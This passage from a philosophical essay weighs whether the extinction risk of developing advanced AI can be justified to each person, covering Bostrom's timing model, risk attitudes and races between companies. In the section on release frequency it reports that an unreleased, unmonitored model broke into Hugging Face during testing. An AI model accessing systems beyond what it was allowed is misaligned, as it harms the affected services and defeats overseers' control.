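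A tax could change this. If each of the nine winners gave up 0.6, all ten people would end up at 6.4 in the good outcome. A fully informed observer would then want AI if the good outcome were coming, but not if the catastrophe were. A defender of the ex ante test can therefore use Fleurbaey's argument only if the gains are widely shared and the catastrophe spares no one. Many AI catastrophes would instead kill millions and leave billions alive, some of them richer than before.

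### Who can object to extinction

A justification to each person requires some account of who the persons are. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Civilization and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. Those people would also go through psychological trauma.

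She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two reasons. Someone who dies in a catastrophe has a complaint, and so does someone who spends her last years dreading it. If humanity dies out in 2040, however, nobody will be born in 2100 to be worse off. The loss of civilization isn't a personal reason either, although people alive now may grieve over it. So few people might have a complaint if everyone freely stopped having children, whereas an AI system that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people.

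Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption, which they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing. One could reject it by following the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. Even then, the ex ante test would leave merely possible people with almost no complaint. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, points out that a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his life and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. That gives each couple some 700 quadrillion possible children, so any particular one is extremely unlikely to be born whatever we do.

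Perhaps we owe a justification to whoever will be alive in 2100, even without knowing who they will be. Fischer and his co-author reject this because contractualism is supposed to explain why morality moves us, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to the far future. Their objection seems too quick, since engineers who bury nuclear waste do worry about whoever might dig it up. A duty to future people wouldn't help with extinction, though, because nobody would be alive in 2100 to complain. It would matter a great deal if an AI system took control and kept people alive, because everyone born afterward would have to live under it.

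In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would wrong our ancestors, many of whom sacrificed their lives or livelihoods for posterity, even if everyone alive agreed to it. If they are right, even unanimous actual consent wouldn't be enough. Their argument is easier to accept for soldiers and reformers who had posterity in mind than for people who were just getting by. It is also hard to compare a dead person's complaint with that of someone who is about to die.

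The end of civilization can be terrible even if it wrongs nobody. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to each other, so a gamble could be justifiable to everyone alive and still be wrong because of what it puts at stake. Philosophers also disagree about what makes extinction bad. In an abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton objects to the utilitarian answer that extinction is bad because it reduces total happiness. He argues that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing the dystopia wouldn't matter terribly.

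Children are a simpler case. The roughly two billion people under fifteen can't give informed consent to AI development, but they can still have a complaint against it, because a complaint depends on what someone stands to lose, whether or not she can voice it. They also have the most to lose. If a girl of ten can expect another 65 years, a 1% risk of death shortens her life by nearly eight months on average. For a man of eighty with eight years left, the loss is about one month. Bostrom's calculation covers everyone who already exists, so it includes these children but leaves out future generations.

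Children born between the release of an AI system and a later catastrophe are a harder case. They will be real people when the catastrophe kills them, but most of them might not have existed without the system, because a major technology changes who meets whom and when they have children. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A contractualist can reply that whoever is five years old in 2035 has reason to object to dying at that age. This reply is more convincing for these children than for people who never exist, because someone will actually be five in 2035.

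### Ten patients or a hundred million people

If contractualists discount small risks when someone imposes them, they presumably also have to discount them when someone offers to remove them. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, tests this with a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. This would save 50 lives on average, so the research is the better choice if Arthur adds up expected lives.

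Ex ante, each patient's chance of survival would rise from almost zero to almost one, while each citizen's would rise by one in two million. A contractualist who compares claims one by one has to save the patients. Some philosophers allow weaker claims to add up if they are close enough in strength to the stronger ones to be relevant. Ten people facing paralysis might then outweigh one person facing death, although no number of headaches could. Curran argues that the citizens' claims aren't relevant. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road. If he crosses to help, he runs a tiny risk of being killed by a car. It would be wrong for him not to cross. If he can't put avoiding that risk ahead of the child's life, the citizens can't put avoiding theirs ahead of the patients' lives.

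If the citizens' risks were independent, judging ex post would favour the research, since Arthur could expect about 50 fewer of them to die. But an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none. Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 other people, because he almost certainly saved nobody. Curran counts 100 million complaints of death and discounts each by 99.99995%, so each is far weaker than a patient's complaint.

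One way around this is to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. The citizens' possible deaths would then count as deaths, and together they would outweigh the ten. Curran replies that this would make life impossible. A new flight path might save many passengers time but carry a tiny risk of killing an island's only inhabitant. The passengers' convenience would be irrelevant next to a death, so the flights would be ruled out however small the risk.

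In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran is unsure whether her argument counts against protecting the future or against the theories she applies. She describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project could protect them, but the money could instead cure a patient called Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people would expect a government to build it. But a contractualist has to cure Donald, whether judging ex ante or ex post.

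Curran's best defence is to judge whole programmes rather than single projects. A country that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions in many places can be nearly certain of saving somebody eventually, even though each project will probably save no one. The defence works only ex post, and Curran sees two problems with it. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but its beneficiaries' complaints would still be weaker than Donald's. Officials could also attach a useless project to a successful programme and claim that the programme justified it. She doubts that work on catastrophic risks could ever be nearly certain to save anyone, because each project changes the odds so little. Extinction also can't happen more than once, so there is no long series of cases over which the number of lives saved becomes predictable.

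### Bednets and statistical lives

Fischer and his co-author reach a similar conclusion about charity. They start from the claim that we should spare one person a grave harm instead of sparing many people trivial ones, and they extend it to probabilities. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people have a 1% chance each, and we can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy only half a life, but ex ante contractualism favours Amy because her claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs.

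Finally, they argue that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, improves some people's chances of survival much more than work to prevent extinction improves anyone's. The essay assumes that such work might raise each person's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, which would save 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive on average. The authors concede that work on AI could come first if the risk is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough. They doubted that most people would accept such estimates, so this part of their case depends more on forecasts than on moral theory.

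Critics object that the argument gives too much weight to people we can identify. One critic imagines two missiles, only one of which we can stop. The first will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the second will kill 1,000 city dwellers, but nobody can tell which ones. If a billion people live in the cities, each has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so under the ex ante test we should save Bob. Yet almost everyone would save the thousand. Unlike in Curran's case, we would be certain to save them.

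The objection also applies to bednets. A charity that hands out millions of nets will almost certainly save many children, but it can't predict which, and each child's chance of being one of them is small. By this test, a single patient with a rare disease would have a stronger claim to a billion-dollar cure than any child has to a net. Fischer considers this problem serious but not fatal, because he thinks every moral theory has serious problems and prefers to consult several. That is a reasonable way to use contractualism in charity, but it gives little support to justifying a risk of extinction by this test alone.

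### The same discount on both sides

Under the ex ante test, a person exposed to a 1% risk of death has a hundredth of the complaint she would have if she were certain to die. This makes the risk easier for a developer to justify, but it also weakens her claim to be protected from it. A safety programme that removed a 1% risk of extinction would lower each person's risk of death by one percentage point, so saving a single dying patient could take priority over protecting all eight billion people. A company therefore can't consistently treat the risk as small because each person's share is small, and then ask for safety funding because billions of lives are at stake. Anyone who adds up the lives has to count 80 million expected deaths against the release and the lives that AI might save in its favour.

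The discount has an even stranger consequence when people's interests conflict. Suppose releasing an AI system would cure one man who is otherwise certain to die, do nothing for anyone else, and carry a 1% risk of extinction. His chance of survival would rise from zero to 99%, while everyone else's would fall by one percentage point. His complaint against stopping the release is 99 times as strong as anyone's complaint against going ahead, so the ex ante test favours the release, even though it would kill about 80 million people on average.

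Frick could use his exception for cases where far more well-being is at stake, but he would then be relying on the numbers, which contractualism was meant to do without. A contractualist could also say that the man is asking for help while everyone else is asking not to be put in danger, and that the second request carries more weight. Curran's and Fischer's examples are all about whom to help, so they don't rule out this answer. It would make creating a 1% risk of extinction harder to justify than failing to stop an asteroid that posed the same risk. But each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so the extra weight would have to come from something like Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk by others.

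## Superintelligence as a gamble in each person's interest: Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Applying the ex ante test to AI requires numerical estimates of people's prospects. The fullest attempt to provide them so far is Bostrom's working paper on the timing of superintelligence, released in early 2026. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and estimates the life expectancy of people alive today with and without superintelligence. He doesn't present this as a contractualist test or compare one person's complaint with another's. A contractualist can use the same model but has to apply it to individuals, and the results then depend heavily on who they are and how they feel about risk.

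### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation he can expect only several more months, and if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks we are all in the patient's position, since 170,000 people die every day and most of the rest of us will die within decades. He thinks surgery is a closer comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics have used, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

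His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he rounds the average person's remaining life to 40 years. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that risk never rose with age, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching kills everyone at once with probability x and otherwise gives them the 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

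(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

In the general version, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if success adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the threshold drops to 33%. The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about 1,400 years. It also depends on counting a year of life centuries from now as worth as much as next year. With the 3% yearly discount that Bostrom uses in later models, 1,400 years count as about 33 years and 40 years count as about 18, which gives a threshold of 44%.

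### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, and the heart patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than it lowers people's chance of living to see a successful launch. In his model this means launching once the risk has fallen to

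(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces it. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 0.105. The average person, with 40 years left, should then want a launch when the risk reaches about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, and the remaining risk is about 3%. Very slow progress also favours an early launch because people would be dying while they waited for little extra safety.

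Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research speeds up once a system capable of full deployment exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of these models, the best policy is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models tests that a dangerous system tends to fail, and finds that choosing the launch date based on the results is better than fixing it in advance.

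Better medicine could change this calculation without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years, because that would add less risk of dying than a ten-year delay would today.

Bostrom writes that none of this implies any particular policy. He adds that nobody controls the timing, and that a pause could come too early, drive research underground or become a permanent ban. In the version he posted on a forum, he also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström thinks such caveats mainly let Bostrom disown recommendations that others will take from the paper. This criticism is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery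 "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if we ignore future generations.

### From the average person to each person

A gamble that benefits the average person can still leave others worse off. The numbers in the next few examples are only illustrations. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life and the risk of universal death is 30%. The average person, with 40 years left, can expect 0.7 × 60 = 42 years, so the gamble is slightly better than never launching. Someone with 60 years left goes from 60 to 0.7 × 80 = 56. The gamble raises her life expectancy only if the risk is below 25%, compared with 33% for the average person.

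If success brings 1,400 years of life, this disagreement almost disappears, because even the person with 60 years left gains from launching at any risk below 96%. But the ex ante Pareto principle requires an option to be better for everyone than every alternative, including launching later.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and would be 5% in ten years. A young person has a 99% chance of living that long, and an old person has a 40% chance. Their chances of being alive after a successful launch are as follows.

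| | Launch now | Wait ten years | Loss under the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young person | 80% | 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% | 14 points, if we launch now |
| Old person | 80% | 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% | 42 points, if we wait |

Neither option is better for both of them, so the ex ante Pareto principle doesn't apply. An ex ante contractualist compares their complaints and favors launching now, because the old person's complaint is three times as strong.

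But these percentages leave out how much life each person stands to lose. Suppose the young person has 60 years left and the old one has 8, and that old people who survive the ten-year wait have another 4 years on average. If success adds 20 years to each life, the young person loses about 12 expected years from launching now, while the old person loses about 7 from waiting. The young person then has the stronger complaint, so the contractualist should wait. The two complaints are equally strong when success adds about 40 years, and beyond that the old person's is stronger. So the case for an early launch holds only if success extends life far more than an ordinary medical advance would.

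### Who counts as badly off

Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. Under his timing formula, if the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a man with 8 years left should want a launch immediately, while a girl with 65 years left should want to wait more than 13 years. This understates how long she should want to wait, because the formula gives her the same chance of dying every year, but hardly any children die in the next decade.

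Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, and concludes that it favours an earlier launch. This is close to the contractualist's concern for the old man, but a prioritarian still adds up everyone's weighted gains, so the gains of enough young people could outweigh his.

The old man isn't obviously worse off, either. He has little time left, but he has already had eighty years. Bostrom argues against counting the years people have already lived, and thinks a better measure is how long their whole lives will be. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less.

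Bostrom also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. On that view, the old man would have almost no complaint against waiting, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might cure. He may be right, but someone could also think an eighty-year-old has had a fair share of life regardless of his health.

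Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth is not a reason to prefer waiting. But he doesn't analyze how the gains would be divided between countries. Suppose a woman with 60 years left has only a 1% chance of getting the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, and superintelligence does nothing else for her. If there is no catastrophe, she can expect 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 60 = 73.4 years, so launching superintelligence lowers her life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is above 18%. If she were guaranteed treatment, the threshold would be 96%. For someone like her, a credible promise of access could do more to justify the risk than years of safety research.

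### How much risk a person would take

Few people would flip a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom observes that many would refuse even if winning also paid $10,000, although the bet is even in expected life-years and the money makes it slightly favorable. One explanation is that people value the later years of a very long life less than the next few. He models this by making the value of a life of L years proportional to L^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. At γ = 0, every year counts equally. Studies in health economics suggest a γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as his main figure.

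If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lifespans and ignore discounting, launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ). With a γ of 0.26, this threshold is 93%, not much lower than before. But a person with that γ would also accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining life, which seems reckless. Someone who would accept at most a 5% risk to double her remaining life has a γ of about 0.93, and her threshold for superintelligence is much lower.

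| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of death worth taking to double one's remaining life | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Highest risk worth taking to go from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 23% |

Bostrom says that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his overall conclusions. That is true within the range of risk aversion he takes from health economics, but not for someone as cautious as the person in the last column, who doesn't seem unusual. If she really values her life in the way the formula assumes, even she should accept a one-in-five chance of extinction in exchange for 1,400 years of life.

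People can also dislike risk itself, however much they value the extra years. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of this. To value a gamble, we start with its worst outcome and add the improvement a better outcome would bring, weighted by a function of the better outcome's probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that an even chance of 1,400 years counts as a quarter of 1,400 instead of half. For her, the launch is worthwhile if (1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40, or x < 83%. If success would extend her remaining life only from 40 years to 60, her threshold is 18%.

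Buchak also proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reason. If we raise the probability to the power that gives this ratio, the thresholds fall to about 75% for 1,400 years and 15% for 60. Under Buchak's rule, a developer who doesn't know how the public feels about risk should use figures like these. The 15% threshold is less than half the risk that a plain average allows.

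The rule covers one person at a time, and Mogensen asks how to extend it to a group. In his example, we choose between two lotteries with 100 tickets for Afryea and Beom-seok, who have the same cautious attitude to risk.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Second lottery | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

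Whichever ticket comes up, the two lotteries pay out the same amounts, though sometimes to different people. Someone who cares only about overall outcomes has no reason to prefer either. But Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the second, which guarantees Afryea a million and gives Beom-seok a chance of five million. Mogensen concludes that respecting their attitudes requires choosing the second lottery. We should therefore ask how each person would rate her own prospects, as we do in the ex ante test.

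This works for Bostrom's model because everyone in it already exists. Mogensen argues that it fails for people who might never be born, because they have no level of well-being in the outcomes where they don't exist. He was responding to Richard Pettigrew, who had applied Buchak's rule to the total welfare of future people. Pettigrew found that it could favour extinction, because humanity's survival is a gamble that might go terribly wrong.

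In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Scharding objects that ex ante contractualism ignores differences in people's attitudes to risk, and that some people could reasonably reject the level of risk it allows. Scharding proposes working out a population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it. An average would still expose many cautious people to more risk than they would accept. Suppose nine people would accept at most a 2% risk of death for the benefits of superintelligence and a tenth would accept 90%. The average limit is 10.8%, more than five times what nine of the ten would allow. Using the most cautious person's limit instead would bring back something like a veto. A contractualist might avoid both results by discounting unreasonable attitudes, but that requires a standard for how much caution is reasonable. Buchak's limit is one suggestion, though it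 is hard to see how anyone would prove it right.

### Whose probabilities count

All these examples assume that everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose instead that a developer puts the chance of extinction at 5%, while a woman whose threshold is 25% puts it at 40%. The launch is then in her interest by his estimate but not by hers. If the developer's estimate is used, the party that wants to launch also decides how dangerous launching is. If her own estimate is used, someone who accepts a risk because a misleading advertisement made it look small has no complaint. It seems better to use the estimate that the available evidence best supports, but the evidence on extinction leaves room for enormous disagreement.

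An argument by the economist Philippe Mongin suggests that this would matter even if everyone wanted the launch. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997, Mongin describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some of them expect the bridge to bring a flood of goods and people, which they hope will sweep away the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin calls their unanimity spurious because the first group hopes for what the second would hate, and one of the groups is wrong about what will happen. He denies that such unanimity gives an outside organisation any reason to build the bridge.

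The same thing could happen with AI. Ana wants people to stay in charge of superintelligence and is 90% sure that they will. Ben wants AI to replace humanity and is 90% sure that it will. Each values the outcome they want at 10, the other outcome at 0 and a halt to AI development at 6. Both expect a value of 9 from going ahead, so both favour it. But if they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would no longer favour it, whatever those odds were. Ana favours going ahead only if the chance that people stay in charge is above 60%, and Ben only if that chance is below 40%.

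Mongin thinks that it isn't safe to rely on unanimity even when people agree on both the probabilities and the values. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that they know holds many black balls and very few white ones, look at it privately and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball and assuming that the other had drawn a black one, so someone who hears both answers should conclude that both balls were white and the total is even. The two people will correct the mistake themselves if they tell each other their answers. Two AI companies might similarly each dismiss an unusual test result that would alarm anyone who knew about both results.

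Spurious unanimity is mainly a problem for people who cite polls or votes as proof that a risk is in everyone's interest. Mongin objects to a version of the Pareto principle based on what people prefer. He takes more seriously a principle based on what makes them better off, and the ex ante Pareto principle can avoid his objection if we calculate everyone's prospects from the same probabilities. Someone still has to choose those probabilities, and unanimous support for the launch doesn't help with that choice.

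### Killing a known share of humanity

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity he expects to die. A reader on the forum objected that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, then under the model it must also be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Each person's chances are the same if the victims are chosen at random. The reader thought that nearly everyone would find the second deal horrible, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since in the second the surviving 3% could rebuild.

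Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model shows only that, on certain assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and it leaves out much that matters. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that involves actively killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue. A lottery would also leave people with radically unequal outcomes, even if their chances were equal.

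The reader answered that the later models raise the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of it each year, the best time to launch in the timing model is when the risk is still 32%. In that model, launching then is no better or worse than killing 32% of humanity for certain to give the rest very long lives.

Bostrom is right that the two deals differ, because when a risk is correlated, nobody dies so that others can live longer. The reader is also right that extinction destroys something that a partial massacre would spare. The ex ante test can't reflect either difference, so anyone who judges the two deals differently is relying on some other principle. The least convincing part of Bostrom's reply is his distinction between killing people and letting progress continue. It might excuse a government that decides not to ban AI, but a company that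 launches a system does more than let progress continue.

### More than years of life

Häggström, who also accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent, thinks the model misdescribes what people want. Suppose we asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström doubts they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks they would more likely ask whether we were on drugs. That might only show that people find the question bizarre, and he reports no survey. But a defender of the model who sets such answers aside has to claim to know what people want better than they do, and Häggström considers this paternalistic when everyone might die as a result.

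Many people also care about what happens to others, and Bostrom discusses this concern among people who are already alive. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. Concern for future generations doesn't cancel out, because people who don't exist yet can't wish for anything on our behalf. A contractualist can still count a living person's wish that humanity go on.

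This wish changes the answer less when success would bring a longer life. Suppose a woman with 60 years left cares about humanity's survival as much as about another 120 years of her own life. If success adds 20 years to her life, her threshold falls from 25% to 10%. If success gives her 1,400 years in total, it falls only from 96% to 88%.

Forum readers also objected that the worst outcome in the model is death, which counts as zero, whereas whoever controls a superintelligence might keep other people alive in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the average person's threshold would fall from 97% to 49%, even without risk aversion.

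## One release, many releases or a race: what has to be justified

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström describes the figure more broadly, as the extinction risk Aaronson would accept for continued AI development. Either way, it applies to a single gamble, like the launch in Bostrom's models, but companies release one system after another in competition with each other.

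Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast, and Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He then gave an actual forecast, which happened to be around 2% as well, for the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity was at least as high, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

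### Thirty-five releases

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies may take it with every new Claude or Gemini. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases and first falls below half after 35, at 49.3%. For 35 releases to carry a total risk of only 2%, each could carry a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

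The risks of different releases probably aren't independent. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that a training method every company uses has a hidden flaw, which would be fatal at the first release. The total risk after 35 releases is then still 2%, and surviving the first would show that the rest are safe. This example is too optimistic about AI, though, because a flaw that does no harm in a weak system could be fatal in a stronger one.

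A fixed limit per release also doesn't account for what people get in return for the risk. Aaronson's 2% is in exchange for the answers to all the great questions, which are needed only once. A woman with 40 years left who accepts a 2% risk of death loses nearly ten months of life on average. If every release gave her more than it took away, she would gain from the whole series, however long it was. But if the series adds 20 years to her life only once all 35 releases are complete, her expected remaining life falls from 40 years to 0.493 × 60, or about 30.

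The result also depends on when the counting starts. Once 15 releases have gone well, the remaining 20 are just worth it for her, since 0.668 × 60 is slightly more than 40. A company that does the calculation at that point can therefore justify the remaining releases, even though it could not have justified all 35 at the outset.

### How often the decision comes up

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out safeguards for Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. So one company faced three release decisions in three months. At that pace it would face 35 in about three years, and three companies moving at the same pace would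 together face 35 in about one year.

Companies can also decide to hold back. On 30 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

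Some of the risk comes before any release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that covered only releases would miss this kind of risk. It would also be easy to get around, since a company limited to 1% risk per release could split an upgrade with a 2% risk into four smaller ones.

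Judging everything a company does over some period therefore makes more sense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly does this by requiring a report every three to six months on the risks of all the company's public models and some of its internal ones. But a report on one company can't show how several companies together affect people's prospects.

### When every company adds little

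Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts, and a principle that permits something permits it for everybody in the same position. A developer who says that its own model adds little to the danger therefore needs a principle such as "a company may release a dangerous model if its own release adds little to the total risk". A contractualist then has to consider what people's prospects would be if every company could rely on that principle.

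Suppose five companies can each build a system that carries a 20% risk of extinction, and the risk is the same whether one of them releases it or all five do. Each company can truthfully report that its release adds no risk, because the other four would release theirs anyway. The five reported contributions therefore add up to zero, even though everyone faces a 20% risk.

The releases could still be justified if we judge the principle, because the old man who would die during a delay may have a strong complaint against any principle that makes all five companies wait. But the companies would then have to defend the full 20% to everyone else, and pointing out how little each of them adds would no longer help.

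### Compared with what?

Whether a release improves someone's prospects depends on the baseline, the alternative we compare it with. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's release carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, including the woman with 40 years left. If every company waited, the risk would fall to 3%, but she would have a 2% chance of dying of something else during the wait. If this company held back and its less careful rivals went ahead, the risk would be 15%. The table gives her expected years of life in each case.

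| | If success adds 20 years | If success adds 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases now | 54 | 38.7 |
| Nobody ever builds it | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone waits | 57 | 40.9 |
| Only the rivals release | 51 | 36.6 |

If success adds 20 years, the release is better for her than never building the system but worse than waiting. If success adds 3 years, the release is worse than either. But in both columns it is better than leaving development to the rivals. A company that always uses the last row as its baseline can therefore justify a release that leaves everybody worse off than if nobody had built anything.

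The baseline should be something that the people making the decision could bring about. A single company can't make everyone wait, so it has to choose between the first row and the last. Governments, or the companies acting together, have more options. The release can therefore be the best thing one company can do and still be part of a policy that nobody could justify to the woman.

A company that measures its risks against a world full of rivals also has to measure its benefits against that world, not against a world without AI. If rivals would create the danger anyway, they would presumably deliver most of the cures too. In the table, the woman gets her extra 20 years from the rivals if all goes well, so the careful company can take credit only for lowering the risk from 15% to 10%.

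Never building AI also carries some risk. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even leaving AI aside, because of dangers such as nuclear war and runaway climate change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the risk depends heavily on how developers build it. This is a fair criticism of the Faust parameter and also a reason to compare a release with a slower, more careful one, because a person at risk can complain about any danger that more care would have removed. Yet Amodei uses a different comparison to defend Anthropic's existence, arguing that the company can reduce the overall risk relative to a world without it, where rivals would build AI anyway.

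### A race that each company can defend

Suppose there are two companies, and the benefits are the same whatever they do. A race between them is dangerous, but a company that races alone is more dangerous still, because nobody else at the frontier is doing safety research or building defences. Each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe might then look like this:

| | Second company waits | Second company races |
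|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 4% | 15% |
| First company races | 15% | 10% |

If the second company is racing, the first improves everyone's prospects by racing too, because the risk falls from 15% to 10%. The same is true of the second company if the first is racing. So each can justify its releases to every person alive, given what the other is doing, even though everyone would be better off if neither raced and the risk were 4%.

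Häggström compares the thought that someone else will do it anyway to always defecting in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The companies' profits may well have that structure, but the public's prospects in the table don't, because if the other company waits, waiting is best for everyone. The excuse therefore holds only if the other company really would go ahead, and a company that relies on it should want to find out whether its rival would stop.

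A contractualist can reply to "others would do it anyway" that every company owes people a justification, so none may treat the others' conduct as fixed. If two factories each dump enough poison in a river to kill all the fish, they can't both be excused by the fact that the other would have killed them anyway. A principle that lets each company race because the rest are racing leaves people with a 10% risk when it could have been 4%. People can reasonably reject it in favour of one that requires each company to wait if the others do, unless the delay would be even worse for somebody.

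But suppose the second company will race whatever anyone says. If the first then waits, it raises everyone's risk from 10% to 15%. A woman at risk could complain that the company avoided taking part by leaving her in more danger, and it wouldn't help her much to hear that the other company should have waited too. Contractualists need principles for a world in which some people ignore them, and a principle that requires careful developers to wait while careless ones race seems easy to reject.

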